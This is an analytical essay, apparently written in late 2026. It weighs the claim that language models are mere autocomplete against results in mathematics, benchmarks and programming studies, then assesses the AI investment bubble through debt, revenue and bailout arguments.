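The 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper gave this idea its famous name, although much of the paper dealt with the energy that large models use and the prejudices in their training data. Bender and Hanna then took the argument to a general audience in *The AI Con*. They call "AI" a marketing term that lumps together five kinds of automation, from approving loans to generating text, and prefer "text synthesis machines" for programs such as ChatGPT. They argue that people readily imagine a mind behind fluent language, as users of the ELIZA chatbot did in the 1960s, although ELIZA mostly turned their own statements into questions. They accept some uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look.

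Bender and Hanna come close to the fourth step when they say that companies sell AI as able to do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". Other writers take the step more openly. *Large Language Muddle*, an essay by the editors of the literary magazine N+1 that another site attributes to Truthdig, cites Bender and says that AI can only "recognize and repeat embedded word chains". Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* says that prediction is "the one and only thing" language models do, and uses this to explain why mass job losses and other catastrophes are unlikely. In his 2026 book, Cory Doctorow says that a conscious being is not "a word-guessing app" with more words and computing power, and that more chips and data will no more produce a superintelligence than a horse will give birth to a locomotive.

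### Which steps hold

The first step was true of the models Bender and Koller discussed, which had learned from text alone, but it is no longer true of the leading models. Companies now train models on images and sound as well, and reinforcement learning connects a model's output to facts outside the text, such as whether a program crashes. This connection to the world is much weaker than a child's but stronger than the octopus's.

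Text alone may also teach a model more than the first step suggests. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model was never given the board or the rules. The researchers could still work out the positions of the pieces from the model's internal numbers, and changing those numbers changed the moves it predicted. Othello is far simpler than the world, but the experiment supports Dan Kagan-Kans's suggestion in Transformer that training a system to predict text forces it to build representations of what the text is about.

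The second step depends on what "meaning" is, and philosophers disagree about that. Bender and Koller wrote that training on form "cannot in principle" lead to meaning. Kagan-Kans points out that no improvement in a model could count against this claim, which makes it closer to a definition than a finding. People can define meaning this way, but a definition compatible with every test result can't be used to predict how a model will do on a test.

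If we grant the first two steps, the third follows, and models do not understand language in Bender and Koller's sense. The fourth still does not follow. The Nation compared AI to a calculator, which gives correct answers without understanding anything. Calculation was once a job, and machines took it over without having to understand what the numbers were for. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* (2024), an essay in a Marxist journal, recalls this shift from human to mechanical calculators.

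To get from the third step to the fourth, a defender of the autocomplete view needs the further premise that the tasks in question cannot be done without understanding. That may be true of some tasks, but it has to be shown for each one. When Bender and Koller gave the islander's plea from their octopus example to GPT-2, a model from 2019, they got useless replies. Present chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They were trained on far more text than the octopus overheard, including a great deal about both. Either these models have some understanding, or good advice of this kind doesn't require it.

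The same gap appears in arguments about danger. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum review of Doctorow's book, objects that a virus is not conscious either and can still have enormous effects. The reviewer agrees with most of what Doctorow says about companies and work, and faults him only for treating that analysis as evidence about what AI will be able to do.

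One can reject the fourth step without believing that machines have minds. The Spectre essay says it does not mean to imply that neural networks think or are conscious. It uses "learning" to mean only that a machine could not do a general task before training and could afterwards. It sides with neither "doomers" nor "debunkers", and criticizes some debunkers for raising their standards whenever a model improves. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly distinguishes deep, humanlike understanding from skill, and gives AI full credit for prizes and discoveries.

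### Mechanism and reliability

Kagan-Kans's general objection to the autocomplete view is that describing a mechanism does not prove it insignificant. He compares the view to a favourite argument of people who deny climate change, that carbon dioxide cannot warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. Even at that concentration it does, because its molecules absorb infrared radiation in ways that nitrogen and oxygen cannot. In both cases, he says, people use words such as "just" and "only" in place of an argument.

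He is right that a modest-sounding mechanism can have large effects, but the comparison cannot show that this one does. Scientists established the effect of carbon dioxide by measuring it, and the abilities of language models need measuring too.

The best reply to Kagan-Kans also starts from how the models work, but it concerns their errors rather than whether they understand. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a lecture he published on his website Pluralistic in December 2025, Doctorow argues that a model trained to produce likely text will make mistakes that look plausible, and that these are the hardest kind to notice.

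His example comes from programming, where people save work by using libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. Suppose the names of the libraries for web pages and Word documents follow one pattern, but the name of the PDF library does not. A model writing code will tend to predict a name for the PDF library that fits the pattern, even though no library has that name, and the faulty line will look exactly like a correct one. If a criminal foresees this and publishes a malicious library under that name, a program containing the line will fetch it.

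A person is supposed to catch the AI's errors, but people are bad at watching for rare events. Doctorow points to American airport screeners, who find water bottles all day but miss the guns that government testers carry through. When an AI is nearly always right, its errors are rare, so its human supervisor can't be relied on to notice them.

Scherer adds that such errors are a defining feature of machines built to produce plausible text, and that agents make matters worse by repeating and amplifying them. The arithmetic supports his concern. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. But at 99.9% per step, the figure rises to about 90%, and an agent that tests and corrects its work will do better still. So errors can be a permanent feature of the technology and still become rare enough for many purposes.

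Doctorow's argument is strongest where checking the AI's work takes almost as much skill and time as doing it. He accepts that experienced programmers save time by using AI to make a web page look right in several browsers, because they can check the result by looking at it.

### What models could do by late 2026

Mathematics is the clearest example of work that is easy to check. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or a model can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. An invented lemma or a false deduction will fail the check, regardless of how the author arrived at the steps or whether the author understood them.

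On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach but said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the next day. In early December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and the main result again came with a Lean proof (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

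These results are very hard to reconcile with the N+1 editors' statement that AI can only repeat word chains. The models drew on existing mathematics, as every mathematician does, but nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for them to repeat.

Another OpenAI project gives a better idea of how often models succeed. Its model produced a great deal of new mathematics, but somebody still had to find its mistakes. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or roughly 9%. It withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). An automatic checker would have caught such an error, but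 more than half the papers had no proof that a computer could check.

Mathematics may suit machines unusually well, but ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, measures a different ability. It puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve every environment and that the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he gives a score of 79% on the standard setup for Claude Fable 5.2. The engineers who adapted the setup deserve part of the credit for the perfect score,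 so the standard scores are the better measure, and they still show a very large improvement in eight months.

Scherer expects errors to pile up over long tasks, and programming offers evidence on this. METR measures the length of a range of programming tasks by how long skilled people take to do them, then estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. Dubach reports in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about twelve hours (719 minutes), and that this length had been doubling roughly every 128 days since 2023. It could hardly have grown so fast if agents mainly amplified their own errors. However, few employers would keep a programmer who failed half the time, and METR notes that progress may be slower on tasks messier than the ones it tests.

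### The prediction of a stall

The N+1 essay, published in autumn 2025, predicted that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". The computer scientist Cal Newport raised the same possibility in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* He explained that after GPT-4 the companies kept building bigger models and training them on more text, but with diminishing returns. They then turned to the later stages of training, which improved models at particular kinds of task. The question of whether progress was slowing dates back to at least December 2024, when the programmer Simon Willison (2024) recommended an essay on it by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl.

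Newport may have been right about the first stage of training, but that did not mean progress as a whole would stop. Kagan-Kans notes that Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 came out within weeks of the N+1 essay, and he credits them with making AI capable of changing daily life. The longer programming tasks, the ARC-AGI-3 scores and the proofs all followed in 2026. The editors set no date, so their prediction could in theory still come true, but they were wrong that progress was already slowing to a stall.

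The mistake doesn't defeat their case against using AI in literature, because most of that case doesn't depend on what AI can do. They object that a few companies own the machines, that those companies trained them on other people's writing, and that literature made this way would be fake however well it read. The forecast mattered more elsewhere in the essay, where it supported the hope that AI's advance was less inevitable than it looked.

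### What programmers produce with AI

Tests show what a model can do under good conditions, and studies of people at work show how much of that ability is useful in practice. The best of these studies are about programming.

The study that sceptics cite most often is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and two colleagues at METR. The researchers recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

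The experiment was careful, and the gap between what the programmers felt and what happened is still a good reason to be wary of testimonials. But they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which companies have long since replaced, so the 19% figure is out of date. Scherer cited it in a 2026 essay as evidence that AI does not raise productivity. The essay also mentions a video from March, and METR had already published newer results by then.

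In February METR (2026) described a second experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten people who returned from the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more). For the newcomers the saving was 4% (range: 15% less to 9% more). Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considered even these results unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks that they did not want to risk doing without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the work on which AI helped most, and METR thought the true speed-up was likely to be larger.

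Programmers report larger gains from AI when asked directly, but their estimates are weaker evidence. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew that programmers' estimates had differed from measured results in earlier research, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

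*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using company records. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software firm told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each person's output before and after they started using AI. Colleagues whose AI use had not changed served as a control group.

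| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that received an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Output per developer slightly more than doubled. Some of the rise came from changes that affected the whole firm, so He and colleagues prefer a more cautious estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Even that is uncertain, since people chose when and how much to use AI. Two stricter statistical methods gave smaller estimates of the effect of starting to use AI, which could be due to chance, though the researchers think these methods miss gains that build up with use.

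The developers do not seem to have met the target by cheating. They did not split their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The share of changes the firm later reversed stayed flat. The gain was much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. That fits the first METR study, whose programmers worked on mature projects, and it suggests that AI helps least with work that depends heavily on knowing a system's history.

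*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. It measured commits, which are saved changes to a project and still some way from a product that anyone uses. Autocomplete tools, which complete a line as the programmer types, raised commits by 40%. The total increase was 140% when interactive agents were added, and 180% with agents that work by themselves. These further increases are evidence against the view that language models are only autocomplete, which implies that agents should be no improvement on the first tools.

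The extra coding produced a much smaller increase in software that reached the public. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that it led to 50% more projects but only 30% more software releases. Quartz (2026) puts the rise in releases at 20%, compared with a 741% rise in lines of code. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app stores, but no increase in total use.

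Their explanation is the human bottleneck that Narayanan expects to remain. Suppose a release takes ten hours of work, four of them spent writing code, and AI cuts those four hours to one. Coding is now four times as fast, but the release still takes seven hours, so the team can make only 43% more releases. In practice, coding may take up an even smaller share of the work. Dubach cites monitoring of 250,000 developers, which found that the median developer wrote code for 52 minutes a day.

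The bottleneck gives the bubble camp a much better argument than the autocomplete view does. A buyer can gain little even from a machine that writes excellent code if the rest of the work takes as long as before. One weakness of this argument is that companies can try to automate the other steps too.

The firm in He and colleagues' study had already started to do this. Each reviewer's workload doubled, and the firm coped mainly by handing reviews to AI, while people approved more changes without a comment. Doctorow had predicted that programmers would spend their days checking machine-written code, but at this firm AI increasingly did the checking. The rate at which changes were reversed stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but a firm reverses only the faults it notices, and fewer people were checking for them.

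*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites more worrying evidence from records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains from AI had persisted by May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. Incidents are failures in software that people are already using, so they can reveal mistakes that reviewers missed. Faros did not run an experiment, and companies that adopted AI quickly may differ from others in ways that also produce more bugs. Still, its records fit Doctorow's claim about errors that look like correct code.

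## What it means to call AI a speculative bubble

The bubble camp predicts a crash partly because it doubts the technology. If AI lets a company write code much faster but release only a little more software, the company may pay less for AI than investors expect. The prediction also depends on prices and debts, which could cause a crash even if the doubts about the technology were mistaken.

### Prices that depend on growth

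An asset is in a bubble when its price is higher than its income can plausibly justify, which depends on how fast that income will grow. Suppose an office building will earn its owner $100,000 next year. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year and expects the rent never to change should pay at most $1.25 million, which is $100,000 divided by 0.08. If the rent will grow every year, the investor subtracts the growth rate from the 8% before dividing. At 5% growth the building is worth about $3.3 million, and at 2% about $1.7 million.

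A price of $3 million could therefore be reasonable or part of a bubble, and nobody can tell which from this year's rent alone. Such prices can also fall fast because they depend on forecasts. If buyers lower their forecast of growth from 5% to 2%, the building loses half its value, even though the tenants still pay the same rent.

Calling AI a bubble doesn't mean that the technology is useless or that AI companies lose money. A drug company may lose money for ten years and still be worth its price because of the medicine it will eventually sell. Hype doesn't prove a bubble either, because investors may ignore a company's boasts and pay a price that fits its real sales.

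### How borrowing becomes dangerous

The American economist Hyman Minsky explained how ordinary lending can become much riskier. He sorted borrowers by how they would repay. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion for three years at 8% to build a data centre.

| Yearly income after running costs | What the company can pay | Minsky's term |
|---|---|---|
| $388 million or more | The interest and the whole loan | Hedge finance |
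| From $80 million up to $388 million | The interest, but it needs a new loan when the old one falls due | Speculative finance |
| Less than $80 million | Not even the interest, so it must borrow more or sell the data centre at a profit | Ponzi finance |

The bottom row is named after a swindler, but a borrower in it may be honest. Minsky argued that good times themselves shift an economy toward the lower rows. Lenders who have seen nearly everyone repay accept thinner margins of safety. Their extra lending raises asset prices, and the higher prices make the next risky loan look safe.

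After that, a small change can do great damage. If the company earns $90 million a year and has to refinance its loan at 10%, its yearly interest rises from $80 million to $100 million. Its earnings no longer cover the interest, so it is now in Ponzi finance even though it has lost no customers. When many borrowers in this position sell assets at once, prices fall and more of them fail.

### Scherer's case for a crash

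Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, published the fullest left-wing version of the bubble argument with the Law and Political Economy Project in spring 2026. He doesn't mention Minsky, but his reasoning is similar:

1. Companies and policymakers greatly overestimate AI. It has brought no measurable rise in productivity across the economy, and most companies see no return on what they spend on it.
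2. The stock market depends on this mistake. The eight most valuable American companies make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and all eight have bet heavily on AI.
3. Big technology companies expect to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025.
4. They borrow a growing part of this money, much of it from private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system under little regulation.
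5. Many data-centre loans fall due within the next few years, while the leading AI developers still lose billions of dollars a year.
6. If revenue comes in more slowly than the markets expect, borrowers will therefore be unable to repay, and a crash will follow.
7. Workers would then lose jobs and retirement savings, even if they had never used AI.

In the second step, the damage would reach people who never chose to invest in AI. A worker with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 has nearly $40,000 in those eight companies. If the companies lost half their value and nothing else changed, the worker would lose nearly $20,000.

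The fourth step needs a qualification. Microsoft and Amazon can repay their debts from the large profits of their older businesses, so in Minsky's terms they are mostly hedge borrowers. The fragile borrowers are companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the private developers who build data centres in the hope of finding tenants. A failure among them would still hurt stronger companies that lend or sell to them.

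The argument does not need its first step. Scherer comes close to saying this when he writes that the risk of a crash is high even if AI proves transformative in the long run, because the loans may come due before that happens.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, makes the case without that step. In a speech on 22 April, which the committee published as *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event Highlighting Economic and Financial Risks* (2026), she said, "I know a bubble when I see one," though she also said that AI had "enormous potential" and that she could not predict its future.

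Like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Warren compares the danger to the 2008 financial crisis. Before that crisis, banks cut up risky mortgages and sold the pieces, until nobody could tell who would bear the losses. Warren argues that banks now lend to AI companies both directly and through private credit funds, which hides the risk in much the same way. In May she wrote to the Treasury and the stock market regulator that the Trump administration's deregulation had made private credit more dangerous and threatened retirement plans, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

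### Why companies need a story about growth

Cory Doctorow thinks many people on the left misunderstand why bubbles form. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, he complains that they blame greed, or an irrational belief in endless growth, and overlook executives' good financial reasons for promising growth.

A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so investors pay far more for a company that they expect to grow. When a company has already sold its product to nearly everyone who might want it, growth slows and its share price falls. Executives paid in shares lose money. The company also loses a cheap way to buy other companies, because it can no longer pay with new shares and has to find cash. It badly needs a new product that could plausibly be enormous. Doctorow says the AI industry offers investors the prospect of replacing workers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he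 warns that ordinary people are following the big investors in and risking their retirement savings.

In the introduction to *In the crosshairs of AI*, published by International Viewpoint, Ashley Smith writes that companies hope AI will lift global capitalism out of a slump that has lasted since the 2008 crisis. One can accept this explanation of the investment without believing that language models are just autocomplete, since one of the two technology workers Smith interviews says it is wrong to dismiss them as next-word predictors.

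Doctorow's account explains why executives would exaggerate, and why share prices would fall sharply if growth stopped. It can't show that their claims about AI's growth are false, because a company with a real new product would tell investors much the same thing.

### How much the spending has to earn

Whether the investment can pay off is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the companies must recover the $650 billion over five years, with a return of 8% a year, in equal payments at the end of each year. The standard loan formula gives the payment:

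650 × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) ≈ $163 billion a year

The companies must have that much left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If they have half of each dollar of revenue left, they need about $326 billion of revenue a year. This figure depends heavily on both assumptions, as the table of required yearly revenue shows.

| How long the equipment earns money | 30% of revenue left | 50% left | 70% left |
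|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $841 billion | $504 billion | $360 billion |
| 5 years | $543 billion | $326 billion | $233 billion |
| 8 years | $377 billion | $226 billion | $162 billion |

The useful life of the equipment is hard to predict. Buildings and power lines last for decades, but a chip may stop earning money well before it breaks, because customers can rent a newer one that does the same work more cheaply. The interest rate matters less. In the main case, raising it from 8% to 12% increases the required revenue from $326 billion to about $361 billion.

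The same companies also use their data centres to run online shops, office software and advertising. If a quarter of the $650 billion would have been spent on these businesses anyway, AI needs to bring in about $244 billion a year. Companies also use AI to improve advertising, but they rarely report how much of their advertising income results from AI.

The example covers only one year's spending. If the companies spent $650 billion every year, they would soon have five years' worth of equipment to pay for at once and would need about $1.6 trillion a year. Warren gave a similar figure in April, when she said the industry would need roughly $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to justify its investments, and that it had earned $20 billion in 2025.

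### Sales and losses by late 2026

Warren's figure for 2025 quickly went out of date. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than actual sales over the past year. Even so, OpenAI alone was earning at more than twice the rate Warren gave for the whole industry in 2025.

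Anthropic grew faster. Its revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to the prospectus it published before selling shares to the public in November (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions about AI and found that most forecasters had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

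Such totals are rough because companies count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer can report either $100 or $80 of revenue. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that a widely repeated figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The $50 billion figure does not count those sales in full.

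Anyone who claimed that few customers would pay for AI was therefore wrong. But the industry's $100 billion in sales is less than a third of the $326 billion in the example, and sales would have to double roughly every year to reach $2 trillion by 2030.

Both companies still lose a lot of money. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, or about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2025, it lost more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue, according to a letter from Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, since an adjusted loss leaves out some costs.

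Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Stan notes that much of this came from a one-off charge, so the total is a poor guide to what it costs to run the business. The company's spending commitments may be a better guide. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic's $895 Billion AI Gamble Could Become Wall Street's Next Debt Nightmare*, takes the $895 billion from contracts disclosed in the company's filing, and adds that its suppliers are already burning cash to honour them. The sum is about 28 times Anthropic's annualised first-half revenue. Anthropic could pay if its sales kept multiplying as they did in 2026, but not if they levelled off, which would leave its suppliers with half-used data centres and their own debts.

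Warren has also asked where the sales come from. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion more in sales, although no outside customer has bought anything. Such a deal can be a sensible way to help a customer get started, and it does no harm if the developer later finds paying customers, but until then it makes demand look stronger than it is. Yang (2026) reports in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* that Warren wrote to Anthropic on 27 October. She asked how much of its growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it, and asked it to explain spending commitments it could not cancel.

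The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the year to the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than that and Anthropic's much faster, so over the year as a whole the two leading developers' sales showed no sign of falling behind the supply of new computing power.

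OpenAI's annualised revenue barely moved between the end of September and the end of November, and Xinhua reports that it was nearly 20% below the company's target. OpenAI told reporters that it was "rapidly growing", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). Two months is a short time, and some of its customers may have moved to Anthropic or Google. Still, a price based on expected growth is hard to sustain when growth pauses.

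### Investors lose patience

By then investors were already nervous. Katie Martin (2026) described their mood on 21 November in a Financial Times column, which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic as *تراجع حمى الذكاء الاصطناعي في الأسواق* ("AI fever recedes in the markets"). The S&P 500 had risen only 5% since January, putting 2026 on course to be one of its worst years in two decades. She wrote that bond investors had tired of questionable debt from technology companies. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had been worth nearly $5.7 trillion at its peak in October. By 19 November it was worth $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

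Share prices fell again on 4 December. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 2.37% and Nvidia lost 7.81%, while Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) links the fall to the news that OpenAI had missed its target.

The day before, senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the suspected diversion of the company's chips. Xinhua reports that investors had also learned Nvidia would probably miss a deadline for filing its accounts. Its share price is therefore an unreliable measure of demand for AI.

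This was a sell-off in one industry and not yet a general crash. The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that most shares outside technology rose that day, including those of housebuilders and shops. The S&P 500 still fell by 1.47% because technology companies make up so much of it. People with ordinary index funds lost money even though most companies' shares went up, as we would expect from Scherer's point about concentration.

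The cost of borrowing adds to the strain. The American government was paying about 5% interest to borrow for ten years, and riskier borrowers must pay more. Traders put the chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate in December at about 95%. If a company has to replace an old loan with a new one, as in Minsky's account, higher rates can make its debt unmanageable.

The technology writer Ed Zitron has long predicted that the AI boom will end when the money runs out. In *Running Dry*, published on 3 November, Zitron (2026) judged that the end was near. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. He estimated that the new money would cover less than three months of OpenAI's computing costs, and suspected that the company had raised it partly out of desperation.

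Zitron's own figures weaken that suspicion. OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, and he records another $65 billion since then from Amazon and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Adding the $11 billion brings the total to about $149 billion, which would last more than three years at the third quarter's rate of loss. The losses may grow, and an operating loss excludes some of a company's spending, but OpenAI was not about to run out of cash.

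A better test came sixteen days after he wrote, on 19 November, when Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest public share sale on record. The sale showed that investors were still willing to fund at least one AI company. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price, which made the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion.

Investors had been more cautious than the record suggests. Zitron notes that reports a few weeks earlier had put the expected valuation at $2 trillion or more. Martin thought the sale was more likely a sign that the boom was ending than a triumph, because very large share sales often come near the top of a boom. The evidence up to early December therefore supports a narrower version of Zitron's claim, that lenders and investors had become choosier but were still providing money.

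### A crash without a failure of AI

Scherer admits that AI could succeed slowly and still cause a crash, and this follows from the arithmetic. The $650 billion must be recovered within five years. If customers pay nothing for the first two years, because offices take time to change how they work, the equipment has only three years left to earn, and interest will have built up. The revenue required in each of those three years rises from $326 billion to about $588 billion. Even if AI met every reasonable expectation by the fourth year, the original investors would still lose money.

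Investment can also fall because the companies have finished building. Martin quotes Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of the bank Goldman Sachs, who is optimistic about AI's economic benefits but warns that companies will eventually finish building up their huge stock of equipment. Orders for new chips would then stop growing and might shrink, even if customers were using all of the data centres' capacity. He doesn't expect this in 2027.

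The bank UBS, also cited by Martin, estimates that AI construction accounts for more than half of the growth in world trade and all of the growth in American investment. Much of the money that South Korea and Taiwan earn from selling chips goes back into American shares, which helps finance more construction. If demand for AI fell short, trade, investment and share purchases could all weaken together.

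A crash would therefore be poor evidence that AI is weak. Share prices and AI's abilities can move in opposite directions even within a week. Major American share indexes fell to seven-month lows on 19 November, the day before Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Investors could not tell from the proof whether anyone could repay a data-centre loan, and its correctness did not depend on share prices.

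A crash would not make AI harmless. A bankrupt company's models could pass to its creditors or competitors, and its data centres would probably be cheap to rent. A shortage of money might slow the training of new systems, which people who fear losing control of them would welcome. But it might also lead companies to cut the staff who test models for danger, or to accept customers they would once have refused. Scherer tells readers in his title to worry about the bubble and not the apocalypse, but his argument about debt gives no reason to think that only one can happen.

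### Who would pay for a crash

Arguments about a bailout began long before any AI company needed one. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested to the Wall Street Journal that the federal government could provide a "guarantee" for investment in AI infrastructure. A government that guarantees a loan promises to pay the lender if the borrower fails to, so the lender takes less risk and charges less interest. Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech, Critics Fume* quotes a critic who said the industry wanted the government "to prop up the bubble before it bursts".

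Friar appeared to withdraw the suggestion within a day or so, according to Truthout. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, then said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. Warren was not satisfied, and pointed out that OpenAI had asked the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, according to *Sen. Warren presses Trump admin on potential AI bailout plans*. Altman's statement is consistent with that request, since a tax credit reduces the cost of building whether or not the builder later fails. But guarantees and tax credits both use public money to make private investment cheaper.

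Warren has pursued the subject ever since. In November 2025 she asked the administration whether it planned to prop up AI companies, and raised its close ties with AI executives and donors (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In January she accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public share its losses (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Before Anthropic's share sale she warned that the company could leave Americans "holding the bag", in the words of Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant* (2026). The day after the sale, watchdog groups urged lawmakers to rule out any taxpayer rescue (Common Dreams, *'Not One Dollar'*, 2026).

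A promise not to bail out AI companies would be hard to keep. Congress approved $700 billion for Wall Street in 2008 because bank failures threatened everyone who depended on credit. Lawmakers could let an AI developer go bankrupt without much risk to the public, but if its failure endangered banks or pension funds, they would face the same pressure for a bailout as in 2008.

### What to do before a crash

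Whether a promise could hold therefore depends on how much banks and pension funds stand to lose, which nobody knows. In January 2026 Warren and other senators asked the Treasury to find out, but it did not confirm that it would. In June she and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act, which the Senate Banking Committee describes in *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026). Under the bill, a Treasury research office would collect figures from banks, insurers, private credit funds and others on their loans to AI companies and their holdings of AI shares. A council of financial regulators would then report publicly on how a shock could spread and recommend ways to limit it.

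The bill is modest and makes sense to people who disagree about whether AI is a bubble. If the debts turned out to be small and held by those who could absorb losses, the report would show that too. The bill's chances of passing have improved because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in 2027, though President Trump could veto it.

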